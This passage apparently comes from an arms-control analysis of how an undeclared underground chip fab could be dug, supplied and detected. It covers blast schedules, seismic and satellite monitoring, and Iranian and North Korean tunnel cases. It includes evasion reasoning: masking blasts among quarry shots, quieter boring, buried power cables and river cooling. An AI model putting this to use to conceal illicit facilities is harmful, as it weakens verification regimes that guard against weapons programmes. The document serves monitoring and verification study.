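Excavation now takes far less labour per cubic metre. Even if each of the 60,000 had served for only one year, the average would be 25 m³ per person per year. DUNE's excavation workers logged a little over a million hours, or about 500 working years, which is roughly 540 m³ per person per year. At that rate, the reference fab's 0.7 million m³ would need 1,300 working years, or about 550 people throughout the digging. The comparison leaves out office staff and suppliers, but a state would now have to keep hundreds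 of miners quiet instead of tens of thousands.

Project 816 also gives some idea of how well a closed state could keep such a secret from its own citizens. In *The Nuclear Secret Under Chongqing's Mountains* (Zheng, 2022), a local driver recalls knowing nothing about the plant until the government revealed it in 2002. This is one person's memory of a period before anyone could buy sharp satellite images.

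### A schedule for the reference fab

A reasonable central assumption is that crews remove 1,000 m³ a day once the access tunnels are in. At that rate, excavating the full 0.7 million m³ takes 700 days. Crews would have to dig 250 m³ a day from each of the four halls, and trucks would have to haul away about 100 loads of spoil a day. The table adds a fast and a slow case. Its times are slightly too long, because some of the 0.7 million m³ is removed while digging the access tunnels.

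| Case | Access tunnels, 600 m each | Rock removed per day | Time for 0.7 million m³ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 120 days at 5 m a day | 2,000 m³ | 350 days | 1.3 years |
| Central | 150 days at 4 m a day | 1,000 m³ | 700 days | 2.3 years |
| Slow | 240 days at 2.5 m a day | 400 m³ | 1,750 days | 5.5 years |

The slow case is roughly the pace that the crews in Japan and South Dakota achieved. The central case is two and a half times faster than either, on the argument that four halls with level access give crews more faces to dig and make the rock easier to remove. That argument is sound but incomplete, and a state with little experience of building large caverns should expect a pace closer to the slow case. The fast case requires good rock, few interruptions and 200 truckloads a day, or one every seven minutes around the clock.

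The digging would speed up after the roofs were opened, because the roof takes longer per cubic metre than the rock below it, as it did at Hyper-Kamiokande. If the fab's crews removed 500 m³ a day while finishing the internal tunnels and opening the roofs, then 1,500 m³ a day in the benches, they would still need about 700 days, but they would spend the first 440 on little more than a third of the rock. An analyst who projected the finish date from the growth of the heap in the first year would greatly overestimate how long the work would take.

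These totals exclude site investigation, which took about a year at Hyper-Kamiokande and would leave little to see beyond drilling rigs and a small exploratory tunnel. The schedule ends when crews have cleared the last bench and fit-out can begin. At Hyper-Kamiokande, work on the detector's tank was due to start the month after the digging ended.

### How many blasts, and how large

The reference fab would need about 1,600 rounds:

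- **Access and internal tunnels:** 120,000 m³ at 240 m³ a round, or 500 rounds.
- **Top headings:** the upper 9 m of each hall, about 171,000 m³ in all. Crews would open each one in three passes of some 250 m³ a round, which makes about 690 rounds.
- **Benches:** the remaining 391,000 m³ at 1,000 m³ a round, or about 390 rounds.

The central schedule involves about two blasts a day for more than two years. Smaller bench blasts would raise the total number of blasts above 2,000.

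A tunnel round uses perhaps 1.5 kg of explosive per cubic metre of rock, and a bench blast about 0.5 kg, because the rock in a bench has a free side to move towards. A tunnel round would therefore take about 360 kg and a bench blast about 500 kg. The whole job would use some 630 tonnes, which someone has to make, deliver and store.

Crews detonate this explosive in sequence over several seconds, so that each group of holes breaks rock into the space the previous group opened. The amount that explodes at the same instant is the charge per delay. With 100 holes fired five to ten at a time, it would be about 20 to 40 kg.

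That limits the shaking nearby. SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, measured vibration from tunnel blasts and found that the ground's peak speed fell about a hundredfold over 350 m. Even moderate disturbance to people above ground was very unlikely 450 m from the tunnel. Vibration from individual blasts ranged from a fifth of the average to five times the average. Villagers a kilometre from a fab would probably feel nothing, so detecting the blasts would require instruments.

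### What magnitude the blasts would have

Seismologists describe the strength of a blast on the same magnitude scale as an earthquake, where each whole step means ten times more ground motion. A fit to 322 detonations in California and Nevada, nearly all of them fired in one instant, gives

M = 0.31 + 0.50 log₁₀ W

where W is the charge in kilograms. A 360 kg tunnel round would have a magnitude of 1.6 if it went off all at once. Counting only a 30 kg delay, the magnitude would be about 1.0. The true value for a delayed round probably lies between these.

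Rock type can lower the magnitude further. *Seismic DAS observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (2025) describes an October 2023 test in Nevada in which the equivalent of 16.3 tons of TNT produced a magnitude of 1.7. The formula predicts 2.4 for that charge, and 1.7 for one of only about 600 kg. The difference is presumably because dry tuff, a porous volcanic rock, absorbs much of the energy. In *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) call such a shortfall the deficit. They measured it for many kinds of blast in the former Soviet Union, relative to the signal expected in hard rock under ideal conditions. A fab builder would want hard rock for the roof, however, and hard rock carries the signal well.

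A blast's magnitude is not a reliable guide to the size of its charge. *Seismic Impact of Industrial Blasts in Western Siberia and Induced Seismicity* covers mines that all fired their charges in sequence. On average, magnitude rose only slightly with either the total charge or the charge per delay, and individual blasts varied widely around that average. For the fab, the evidence only narrows the expected magnitude to between about 0.5 and 1.7.

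A builder gains little from using smaller charges. By the formula, cutting the charge tenfold lowers the magnitude by only 0.5, and the crew then has to fire about ten times as many rounds.

### How far away instruments can pick them up

Seismic stations close to the site would almost certainly detect the blasts. Olkiluoto has 18 stations on the surface, in tunnels and in boreholes, which can register events down to magnitude −2.0 or below. Heikkinen reports that these stations have located every excavation blast. Their data also provide Finland's nuclear regulator with evidence that nobody is digging an undeclared tunnel nearby.

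It is less certain whether blasts can be detected a few kilometres away. Heikkinen cites measurements by Altmann in the Gorleben salt dome in Germany, where blast signals were 20 to 130 times as strong as the background noise at surface stations about 1.1 km away. If the signal weakens with the square of the distance, as Finch found for boring machines, it would fall to the noise level between 5 and 13 km away. Heikkinen, however, gives a detection range of one to several kilometres for blasts.

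Noise can obscure blast waves even at a much closer sensor. *Characterization of the seismic environment at the Sanford Underground Laboratory, South Dakota* (2010) describes an attempt to time waves from blasting at the 4,850-foot level of the mine that now houses DUNE. At the shallowest seismometer, about 1.4 km higher up, background noise kept the researchers from identifying the first arrival. Timing a wave's arrival precisely is harder than detecting that a blast happened.

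Regional networks have recorded small events from much farther away. Between May and December 2013, a network covering a radius of 50 km around a planned nuclear power plant in Finland automatically detected seven of eight earthquakes with magnitudes from 0.1 to 1.0, a range that overlaps with the fab's weaker rounds. It also located 74 events at known quarries and mines, with an average error of 2.9 km. Of its 214 detections, 120 were false. A similar network would probably register many of the fab's rounds and could be used to identify the right group of mountains, though perhaps not the right valley.

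Such networks usually belong to the state that owns the ground, and a cheating state would not share the recordings. Foreign stations, which may be hundreds of kilometres away, pick up the largest mine blasts, such as those in Wyoming's coalfields, where charges above 1,000 tonnes register at magnitude 3 or more. But a round of magnitude 1.5 moves the ground about 30 times less, and other states would probably miss it without stations inside the country or just across a border.

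An agreement could close that gap by letting inspectors place sensors around suspect mountains. Heikkinen cites an estimate of $100,000 to $400,000 for a system of 8 to 15 stations that would last 10 to 15 years, plus a full-time analyst. Inspectors could also use fibre-optic cable, because vibration anywhere along the cable affects the light travelling through it. In the 2023 Nevada test, a cable recorded the explosion at distances from 27 m to 1.1 km. *Seismic Monitoring of Underground Vibration*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compares buried cable with surface geophones for detecting unexpected activity at repositories. Either system would cost little compared with a fab, but inspectors would first need a reason to suspect a particular mountain and permission to go there.

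Digging sometimes triggers earthquakes that produce a stronger signal than the explosives. Husen, Kissling and von Deschwanden (2012) recorded 112 earthquakes in less than two years while crews dug part of the Gotthard Base Tunnel in Switzerland. The largest, at magnitude 2.4, damaged the tunnel, and people on the surface felt it strongly. The stress that causes such earthquakes rises with depth, and the Gotthard runs under much more rock than the 350 m above the reference fab, so digging the fab is unlikely to trigger one that large.

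### Telling the rounds from quarry blasts

Recording a blast is of limited use if hundreds of others look the same. In Shandong, a Chinese province with many coal mines, the seismic network logged 3,475 natural earthquakes and 2,705 other events between 2018 and April 2025. Two more blasts a day, if strong enough for the network to log, would nearly triple the number of other events. An attentive seismologist would notice the increase, but that seismologist would be a state employee.

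One standard method for telling blasts from earthquakes looks for the regular pattern of peaks and dips that delays between charges leave in the signal's frequencies. *Discrimination between quarry blasts and micro-earthquakes using spectral analysis* (2021) applied this method to Israeli recordings made 5 to 200 km from the source. Tunnel crews also use delays, so if the method identified a fab's excavation blasts as blasts, they would still look like quarry blasts, as the builder would want.

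Goddard (2025), in *Application of UMAP and XGBoost to Pg and Lg wave amplitudes*, describes an effort at the US Air Force's nuclear monitoring centre to use machine learning to distinguish mining events from earthquakes. Goddard names weak signals and sparse stations as the main obstacles for small explosions, and both would apply to blasting for an underground fab.

Timing and location are probably better clues than the shape of the signal. Quarries tend to blast in daylight, many of them only a few times a week. A crew digging around the clock fires whenever a round is ready, or at every shift change, as at Hyper-Kamiokande. Regular blasts at night under a mountain with no registered quarry would be hard to explain. A builder could avoid this pattern by firing only when a nearby mine does, but each face would then sit idle for part of the day and the schedule would move towards the slow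 case.

A builder could also avoid explosives. Finch puts the vibration from a boring machine at between half and a hundredth of that from blasting, which is comparable to moderate or heavy street traffic. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, researchers monitored a boring machine for 42 days from stations about 1, 3 and 5 km away. Heikkinen, citing work at Olkiluoto, puts the practical range of such monitoring at 1 to 1.5 km and rules out locating a machine beyond 2.5 km. Wire saws and water jets are quieter still. These methods could hide the access tunnels from all but the nearest sensors. Using them to dig 562,000 m³ of halls in hard rock would probably add years, and no project described here has dug large halls that way.

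### Whether the ground above would move

Satellites can sometimes measure the slight sag in the ground above an excavation after crews remove rock, though they cannot detect the sound of a blast. Interferometric SAR (InSAR) compares two radar images of the same place and can reveal movements of a few millimetres. Heikkinen notes that surveyors have used interferometry to detect changes caused by tunnel construction.

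The movement is largest over shallow tunnels in soft ground. If a tunnel with a 60 m² cross-section lies 20 m down and soil equal to 1% of its volume squeezes in, the street above can sink by about 2 cm. InSAR can easily measure that, particularly in cities, where buildings reflect radar consistently from one pass to the next.

Hard rock barely moves. Even if the fab's roofs sank by 10 mm over their full 23,000 m², more than the much wider roof at Gjøvik sank, the lost volume would be only 230 m³. Spread over a circle at the surface with a radius equal to the 350 m depth, that loss would lower the ground by an average of 0.6 mm, too little to separate from noise. Under only 50 m of rock, the same loss would lower the surface by about 3 mm, near the limit of what radar can detect.

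*A Unified Conceptual Framework for Gravitational Instabilities* (2026) lists further limits of InSAR. It measures only the part of the movement towards or away from the satellite. It also averages over patches of ground and needs the surface to look alike in successive images, so it can understate small, local movements. Forest and snow, both common on mountains, make this worse.

Water could produce a larger effect. A tunnel drains the cracks around it, and the cracks close a little as their water pressure drops, sometimes over a much wider area than the tunnel. This depends on the site, and some sites, like Hyper-Kamiokande's, are already dry. Builders can also inject cement into the rock ahead of the face to keep water out. Heikkinen treats falling water pressure in boreholes as a possible sign of undeclared tunnelling, along with nitrogen compounds that explosives leave in the drainage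 water. Inspectors could check for both, but only from the ground near the mountain.

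## What portals, roads and utilities show from above

Before crews can blast inside a mountain, they have to build a road to it, level ground for their machines and cut a rock face to drill, all in the open. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every five days, with pixels 10 m across. The Sentinel-1 radar satellites cover the same ground every 6 to 12 days, and both sets of images are free. The American company Planet sells almost daily photographs with 3 m pixels. Other companies sell photographs with pixels of half a metre or less, but customers usually have to request a particular place.

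### A new dig near Isfahan

A mountain near Behjatabad in central Iran is a recent example of how a dig begins. The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility* gives a chronology from the Institute for Science and International Security. Sentinel-2 images show that crews began clearing the land where the entrance and administrative area would later stand between 7 and 12 December 2025. Cook (2026) reports in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that by January a new road led from there towards the future tunnels. A tunnel took shape on the eastern edge by April 2026, and another in the west about two months later. A sharper image on 24 November showed at least four active entrances, several checkpoints, a perimeter wall and a probable explosives store.

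In *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (a UGF is an underground facility), Lair (2026) uses Planet's images to date the start of construction to January. The difference in dates may only reflect whether a cleared patch counts as construction. Lair expects five entrances and identifies staging areas, support buildings and a site for making concrete. Crews first tried the western face of the mountain but gave up after a few months. Lair suspects the ground there was poor, because the spoil was red or burgundy, while the other entrances yielded grey and gold rock.

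The first clearing came about four months before the first visible excavation, which in principle gave observers that much warning. Lair's article, however, did not appear until 19 November 2026, when the clearing had been visible in free images for eleven months. It credits a Twitter user with finding the site, and Cook calls the location previously unidentified. Intelligence agencies may have noticed the clearing sooner, but outside analysts could date it to within five days only because they already knew where to look.

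### The surface works in order

For the reference fab, the table uses the same four months of preparation and then the central digging schedule, in which crews clear the last hall in about month 32. The later dates are estimates, and a builder could change the order.

| Surface work | What it looks like | Images needed | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and terrace | Pale strip with cut banks; level yard | Sentinel-2 | 0 to 3 |
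| Workers' camp | Rows of identical cabins | 3 m pixels | 1 to 4, larger after 32 |
| Portal cut | Notch in the slope with a steep face | 3 m pixels for the notch, under 1 m for the opening | 3 to 4 |
| Explosives store | Small structure inside earth banks, set apart | Under 1 m | 3 to 4 |
| Concrete plant | Silos, heaps of sand and stone, mixer trucks | Under 1 m | 3 to 6 |
| Haul road or conveyor | Wide worn road, or a thin straight line on supports | Radar or Sentinel-2 for a road, under 1 m for a belt | From 4 |
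| Ventilation shafts | Small pad or concrete structure on the slope above the halls | Under 1 m | 9 to 32 |
| Substation | Transformers in a fenced yard; pylons or a cable trench | 3 m for the route, under 1 m for the equipment | 24 to 36 |
| Water supply | Trench, tanks and a pump house | 3 m for the trench | 24 to 36 |
| Perimeter | Graded strip, then a wall or fence | Sentinel-2 for the strip, under 1 m for the wall | Any time |

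A two-lane road with its verges and banks is about 12 to 15 m wide, enough to fill a Sentinel-2 pixel, whereas a 6 m portal is too narrow. Free Sentinel-2 images can reveal the scar around an entrance, where crews have stripped away soil and loose rock to reach a firm face, but an analyst needs a sharper image to see the opening itself.

The size of the camp depends on how many workers live at the site. At four to a cabin, the 550 or so people who dig the reference fab would need about 140 cabins. Fit-out takes many more people. Intel expects a pair of fabs to take more than 15 million working hours, or 7.5 million each. If crews worked most of those hours over two years of fit-out, the site would average about 1,900 people, and the camp would have to more than triple in size just as the digging ended. A state could house the workers in a nearby town instead, but would then need dozens of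 buses a day.

The explosives store can be small. The fab's crews would use about 0.9 tonnes a day, so a two-week supply is 13 tonnes, which fits in one or two shipping containers. Crews can also mix some explosives at the rock face from ingredients that are much safer to keep, which would make the store even smaller. The bank of earth around the store and its distance from the other buildings make it recognizable from above.

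A concrete plant appears early because crews spray concrete onto the rock after almost every blast, and it would still be useful during fit-out. Intel's Fab 42 took 92,000 m³ of concrete, or 11,500 loads in 8 m³ mixer trucks. Structural steel for one fab, taken as half of what Intel lists for a pair, adds about 1,300 truckloads. Over two years of fit-out, the concrete and steel together average 18 loads a day, compared with about 100 truckloads of spoil a day during the digging. Heavy traffic at the portal would therefore fall when fit-out began, although smaller vehicles might become more common.

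Sentinel-2 would probably miss a roofed spoil conveyor because it is only a few metres wide, but sharper images would show its supports and loading hopper.

### Six years of images from Pickaxe Mountain

Outside analysts have photographed Iran's tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain since construction began in late 2020. In 2023, the Los Angeles Times reported four entrances, each 6 m by 8 m. Two are on the east side and two on the west. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, counts a fifth to the south. It had a bank of dirt in front of it in September 2025, and Rodgers infers that nobody was using it.

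For its 2026 study, CSIS compared six years of Sentinel-1 radar images of five points of interest and the roads between them. Undisturbed desert looks dark on radar, while buildings, walls and graded roads reflect more of the signal back to the satellite. A patch that brightens between two images has probably gained something hard or angular. CSIS made a similar comparison with Sentinel-2 photographs, which record where fresh soil appears and disappears. It then checked the results against high-resolution photographs from 9 July and 9 August 2026. It found three phases:

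- **2020 to April 2024:** heavy construction, with a lot of newly bare soil, probably from road building.
- **April 2024 to January 2026:** much less change, apart from some construction in late 2025.
- **From January 2026:** stronger radar returns along every road at once and near the portals, while the amount of bare soil fell.

CSIS interprets the third phase as vehicles, materials and hard surfaces on ground that crews were no longer digging up. The July photograph supports this by showing new concrete on the roads and outside the portals, and thicker protection at the south and east entrances than in September 2025. CSIS judged from these changes and the flattened spoil heaps that work had probably moved from excavation to fit-out. The roads were busier in 2026 than in any earlier year.

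Other photographs from the start of that phase fit this account. The Jerusalem Post reports that crews were pouring concrete over an extension of the western entrance by 10 February 2026 and had recently reinforced an eastern entrance. Dump trucks, cement mixers and truck-mounted cranes were moving around the site.

The quiet second phase is harder to interpret because Iran built a wall around the whole mountain during it. *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Secret Nuclear Tunnel Complexes* (Albright and Burkhard, 2025) describes crews levelling a strip around the base in late March 2025 and putting up wall panels from the north and east. The images also show drainage culverts and trenches, some possibly for lighting and camera cables. By September, the wall was complete and a fence was going up behind it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. CSIS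 probably recorded little change because it was measuring the portals and roads. Little surface change is therefore weak evidence that builders have stopped, especially since crews can dig for months without altering anything outside except the spoil heap.

The radar result is also ambiguous on its own. Smooth concrete often looks dark on radar because it reflects the signal away from the satellite, so paving alone may not explain the brighter roads. Barriers, parked machinery or stacked materials could have contributed. CSIS needed the sharp photographs to tell which of these did.

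The surface works at Pickaxe Mountain have shown the order of events more reliably than the finishing date. In April 2025, Albright and Burkhard inferred from the new wall that Iran expected to start operating relatively soon, although the wall had gaps and the roads were unpaved. In 2026, CSIS still doubted that the plant could enrich uranium, because construction continued and it saw no tighter internal security and only construction vehicles. CSIS could not confirm or rule out an Israeli claim that Iran had already moved centrifuges inside. Water may have caused some of the delay. The Institute saw it flowing steadily out of the main eastern entrance, the last of the four entrances to get significant stabilisation work.

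The timing of a perimeter wall is an unreliable guide to when digging began. Iran walled Pickaxe Mountain more than four years after it started digging, but began the outer barrier at Behjatabad within a year. That barrier will probably enclose 12,000 acres (49 km²). A state trying to hide a fab could omit the wall or put the site inside an existing military area.

In the latest public statement about Pickaxe Mountain, on 26 November 2026, President Trump said the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there, Cook reports. That could mean the outside work is finished, Iran has paused, or crews are working where satellites cannot see them.

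### The smallest portal a fab could use

A fab's lithography machines, or scanners, are large but travel in pieces. According to Engineers Ireland, the first EUV scanner at Intel's Irish plant arrived in four Boeing 747 freighters and more than 35 trucks, with no piece weighing more than 15 tonnes. The assembled machine spans four levels of the building, and its cleanroom section is as big as an American school bus. Intel raised the standard ceiling by 3 m to fit the cranes that assembled it. An underground builder would likewise need the extra height inside the hall rather than at the portal.

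The newest generation, called High-NA, weighs about 150 tonnes and comes in 250 crates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*. TechSpot adds that it needs 13 truck-sized containers.

A portal's size can be tested against the containers used to ship lithography equipment. The Dutch manufacturer VRR makes one called the RZX (VRR, *RZX Container*). Cargo Guide International lists it as 4.98 m long, 3.18 m wide and 2.82 m high, with a maximum loaded weight of 16.4 tonnes. VRR (2022) describes a larger one, built for ASML, that is more than 7 m long and 3 m wide. It can carry the weight of three London double-decker buses, or roughly 36 tonnes. It fits on the main deck of a 747 freighter, which limits its height to about 3 m.

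The top of a 3 m container is 4.2 m above the road when it sits on a trailer with a 1.2 m high deck. Tunnel roofs are usually arched, so the container's upper corners are the tightest fit. With 25 cm of clearance at each corner and straight walls 3 m high below a semicircular roof, the smallest portal is about 4.4 m wide and 5.2 m high.

Chillers need more room. Intel lists the weight of the heaviest as 55 US tons (50 tonnes) but doesn't give its dimensions. If a chiller is 3.7 m wide and 3.9 m high and rides on a low trailer 0.9 m off the ground, the same calculation gives a portal 5.5 m wide and 5.8 m high. The builder could use a smaller portal by bringing chillers in as parts or leaving them outside.

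| Portal | Width × height | Scanner container | Large chiller in one piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest for a scanner | 4.4 × 5.2 m | Fits | Too large |
| Smallest for a chiller | 5.5 × 5.8 m | Fits | Fits |
| Jilantai missile tunnels | 6 × 6 m | Fits | Fits |
| Pickaxe Mountain | 6 × 8 m | Fits | Fits |
| Reference fab's access tunnel | 9 × 7 m | Fits | Fits |

The test can rule out small passages, but any portal large enough for a missile launcher or a large dump truck is also large enough for a scanner. Bends are a stricter limit. CSIS describes the entrances at Pickaxe Mountain as U-shaped, which would weaken the shock wave from an explosion outside and stop a missile from flying straight down the tunnel. A rigid load 3.2 m wide can turn a right-angled corner between two tunnels 6 m wide only if it is shorter than about 10.6 m. The 7 m scanner container could pass on a short trailer,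 but the 18 to 20 m pipe sections that Exyte lowered into its Dresden fab could not.

Fab builders could cut the pipes into shorter lengths, make the bend wider, or leave the approach straight until the large equipment was inside. The last choice would leave a recognisable pattern, because crews would add bends or blast walls only after a long series of heavy deliveries. But a state that feared an attack during construction would want the bends from the start.

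### Air, heat, power and water

A finished fab needs much larger connections to the surface than the digging does. Few published figures exist for a fab of exactly this size, so these estimates rest on rough assumptions. If each of 1,200 tools uses an average of 17 kW, and pumps, fans, chillers and other support systems together use the same amount as the tools, the fab draws about 40 megawatts (MW).

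Nearly all that electricity ends up as heat, which must be removed from the halls. Carrying away 40 MW in dry air that warms by 10 °C would take about 3,300 m³ of air a second. In a single 60 m² access tunnel, that air would move at 55 m a second, as fast as the wind in a severe hurricane. The builder would therefore use water to carry the heat to the surface.

Factories usually get rid of this heat with a row of cooling towers, which evaporate some of the warm water in boxes with large fans on top. Removing 40 MW of heat this way would evaporate about 1,400 m³ of water a day. The towers would cover at least several hundred square metres and give off visible clouds of vapour on cold days. Sharp photographs would show the round fans even before the towers ran, and a thermal camera could detect the heat once they started.

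Cooling the plant with water from a large river would be less conspicuous. Pumping 1 m³ of river water a second through the plant and returning it 10 °C warmer would remove the same heat. If the river flowed at 50 m³ a second, its average temperature downstream would rise by only 0.2 °C. The builder would still need an intake, an outlet and pipes nearly a metre across, but could bury the pipes and put the intake in another waterworks.

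Air for the cleanroom is a smaller problem. Fans recirculate most of it, but the plant must clean and vent the fumes from its tools and replace that air from outside. At an assumed 10 litres a second for each square metre of cleanroom, the flow is 230 m³ a second. At an air speed of 10 m a second, that would require an intake shaft and an exhaust shaft, each about 5.4 m wide. Alternatively, air could enter through one access tunnel and leave through the other at about 4 m a second. This would avoid two openings on the mountainside, but the builder would have to fit filters, fans and fume-cleaning equipment around the traffic, and an attack on either portal could shut down the fab.

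Supplying 40 MW at high voltage requires an ordinary overhead line and a substation of perhaps a hectare. At 33,000 volts, a common voltage for local networks, the current would be about 740 amps, which two or three sets of buried cables could carry from a substation several kilometres away. An analyst might then see a trench for some months, but no pylons. Putting the transformers inside the mountain would hide them too, but would require more excavation and cooling.

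Besides cooling water, a fab needs water to rinse wafers. At 8 m³ a wafer, the reference fab's 140,000 wafers a year need about 3,100 m³ a day before any recycling, and the cooling towers bring the total to up to 4,500 m³ a day. A pipe about 25 cm across could deliver it, so the tanks and treatment plant would be more visible than the pipe. Fabs also use large amounts of nitrogen, often from a plant next door with a distillation column tens of metres high. A builder could replace the column with tanker deliveries, but would need a steady stream of them.

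An enrichment plant also needs power and ventilation, but less of each. Even at a generous 500 watts per centrifuge, including support equipment, Fordow's planned 3,024 machines would use 1.5 MW, less than 4% of the fab's load. Changing the air in its two main halls four times an hour would take about 43 m³ of air a second, or a fifth of the flow to the fab. According to the defence publisher Janes, Iran built two ventilation shafts there that supplied air and removed exhaust.

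Larger enrichment plants have more visible support equipment. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso report in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that the primary power supply and backup generators at Natanz stood above ground, and that Iran moved at least 19 chillers away from their usual places after the June 2025 attacks. They argue that the scattered chillers are evidence that the plant isn't running.

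A missile tunnel needs far less power and ventilation than a chip factory. Crews need fresh air, lighting and a way to clear engine fumes, but the launchers are parked most of the time. A few fans, generators and a modest power line might be enough, and a tunnel with an entrance at each end can draw air straight through.

| | Reference fab | Fordow-sized enrichment plant | Missile tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
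| Power | About 40 MW | Up to about 1.5 MW | Probably under 1 MW |
| Fresh air | About 230 m³ a second | About 43 m³ a second | Depends on vehicles; portals may be enough |
| Cooling at the surface | Large cooling towers or a river | A few chillers | Little or none |
| Water | Up to 4,500 m³ a day | Small | Drinking water and firefighting |

These differences would help identify a fab, but they would appear late. The builders need moderate power for drilling and fans from the first months. They could leave the full power connection, cooling plant and air cleaning until fit-out, which the central schedule puts about two to three years after the first road. Even then, an analyst might not recognise a fab from its utilities alone, since other industries also need power and cooling.

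### Hiding the entrances

A roof can completely hide construction from an ordinary camera. At Taleghan 2, an Iranian military site connected with past nuclear weapons work, crews put a temporary cover over the building they were replacing. An image published by the Institute for Science and International Security shows the cover but none of the work below it. After the cover came off, images showed arched metal frames and a cylinder about 36 m long and 12 m wide, possibly a vessel for containing explosions. Iran then encased the structures in concrete, and the Institute (2026) laid older images over new ones to work out where each structure was.

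A builder could put a similar roof over a portal, but would have to finish it before cutting into the slope and make it large enough for trucks to turn and load inside. For a fab, about 100 loads of spoil a day would still have to leave the building by road, rail or belt. An analyst who found a warehouse against a mountainside, with that much traffic and few deliveries of goods, would have good reason to look more closely.

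Iran has buried many of its tunnel approaches, mainly to protect them. At Pickaxe Mountain, crews extended some entrances outwards with a covered frame and piled rock on top. An older tunnel complex nearby, from 2007, has concrete slabs over its entrances, beneath layers of cement, soil and rock. Someone seeing the finished mounds for the first time could mistake them for natural ground, but archived satellite images show the entrances before crews covered them.

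Iran went further at Esfahan and had covered all three entrances with soil by 10 February 2026, as L'Orient Today reports. In November 2025, the northern entrance had two thick barriers in front of it, placed so that a cruise missile could not fly straight at the door, and vehicles had to take a curved route around a support building. Burying the entrances is a practical way to protect stored material, but a fab under construction could not keep them buried for long because crews and equipment have to pass through every day.

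Some concealment may work for years. At the Shahid Meysami research centre near Karaj, a false red roof covered the ventilation equipment on a probable laboratory. Albright and colleagues described it after an Israeli airstrike had badly damaged the building and Iran had begun to demolish it. A fab builder could hide air intakes or small cooling units the same way, if air could pass through the false roof. Cooling towers for 40 MW would be harder to disguise, because a roof that hid them would also block their airflow.

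Closing an opening late doesn't help against someone who watched it being built. Shortly before the June 2025 attack on Fordow, Iran spent several days capping the two ventilation shafts with concrete. Janes reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American agencies knew how thick each cap was. In a recording published by the DTRA, the US defence agency that studies such targets, Caine described an officer who had followed Fordow for more than 15 years, studying its geology, spoil, shafts, electrical systems and "every piece of equipment going in". The officer also had classified intelligence and knew which mountain to watch, whereas an analyst searching for an undeclared fab would first have to find the site.

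## Telling a fab from a mine, a railway tunnel or a missile base

Satellite images can show that crews are digging into a mountain long before they show why. The United States suspected that North Korea had a nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri, but found empty tunnels. At Fordow in Iran, the United States took about three years to become confident that a guarded mountain held an enrichment plant.

### Kumchang-ri: a suspicion that inspectors could test

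According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, satellite photographs showed pipelines and tunnels under construction at Kumchang-ri in 1989. Americans grew more suspicious when they learned that the military crew that had built Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, was also working there. Some observers thought the dams and pipeline would cool a reactor. The Federation of American Scientists cites South Korean reports of a 3,000-volt line around an artificial lake and a large military force nearby. In October 1998, Kim Deog-ryong, a South Korean opposition politician, said the elite engineers, wiring and dam proved the site was nuclear, and predicted it would yield enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

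These clues fitted a reactor, but most would also have fitted an arms factory or a large shelter. Quinones (1998), a former North Korea desk officer at the US State Department, made this argument in *North Korea's Underground Construction* while the site was still closed to outsiders. Quinones had travelled widely in the region and seen a gold mine, a new highway that needed a tunnel, and a hall inside a mountain for gifts to Kim Jong-il. Quinones also thought that loud blasting next to Yongbyon was for air-defence bunkers. The paper concluded that tunnelling was normal in North Korea and that only a visit could show what the site was for.

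Quinones had also flown near the reported site by helicopter and noticed nothing unusual, but this is weak evidence because he had probably flown over the wrong district. The New York Times had placed the site 25 miles north-east of Yongbyon, whereas the Federation of American Scientists puts Kumchang-ri about 50 miles to the north-west.

North Korea at first said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. It later accepted food aid instead, and the two governments agreed on access on 16 March 1999. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection.

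Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's report on the visit. A team of 14 was at the site from 20 May until the evening of 22 May. After a tour with a local official, the team spent two days underground, choosing its own route and crossing the complex several times. The agreement allowed it to measure and film every underground area of the main complex and to photograph certain buildings outside. The team found almost no finished tunnels, no sign that anyone had installed equipment, and no attempt to hide any part of the site.

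The measurements mattered because the tunnels were empty. The team used them to rule out a reactor and to judge that the site was poorly designed for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel.

Some sceptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment before the inspection. According to the Arms Control Association, they claimed that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site beforehand. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, replied that construction had not reached the stage at which such equipment would arrive. The bare rock supports Rubin, but it also means that the team came too early to see what North Korea planned to install. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) explains that the United States had negotiated a right to return for this reason. Inspectors found the site unchanged on the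 second visit, in May 2000, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. The inspections, ten years after the first suspicious photographs, showed that they did not contain a reactor.

### Fordow: a plant that looked like a military tunnel

The table combines published satellite images with intelligence that emerged later, so it gives a clearer picture of Fordow's early history than outside observers had at the time.

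| Date | What images showed | What other sources add |
|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances | |
| 2001 to 2004 | Two covered entrances and a spoil heap by June 2004 | Iran's archive schedules an enrichment plant to start in September 2001 and finish in March 2004 |
| March 2005 to June 2006 | Little change | Iran had reorganised its weapons programme in 2003 |
| 2006 to 2007 | Building materials and possible cement storage by June 2007 | The CIA notices an anti-aircraft battery in 2006 |
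| Late 2007 | New work that makes one Western ally more suspicious | Another ally follows up, probably with human sources |
| Early 2009 | Much more excavation and construction | Western agencies learn that crews are installing equipment for centrifuges |
| September 2009 | Covers over the entrances and the new excavation | Iran tells the IAEA about the plant on 21 September; Western leaders expose it on 25 September |

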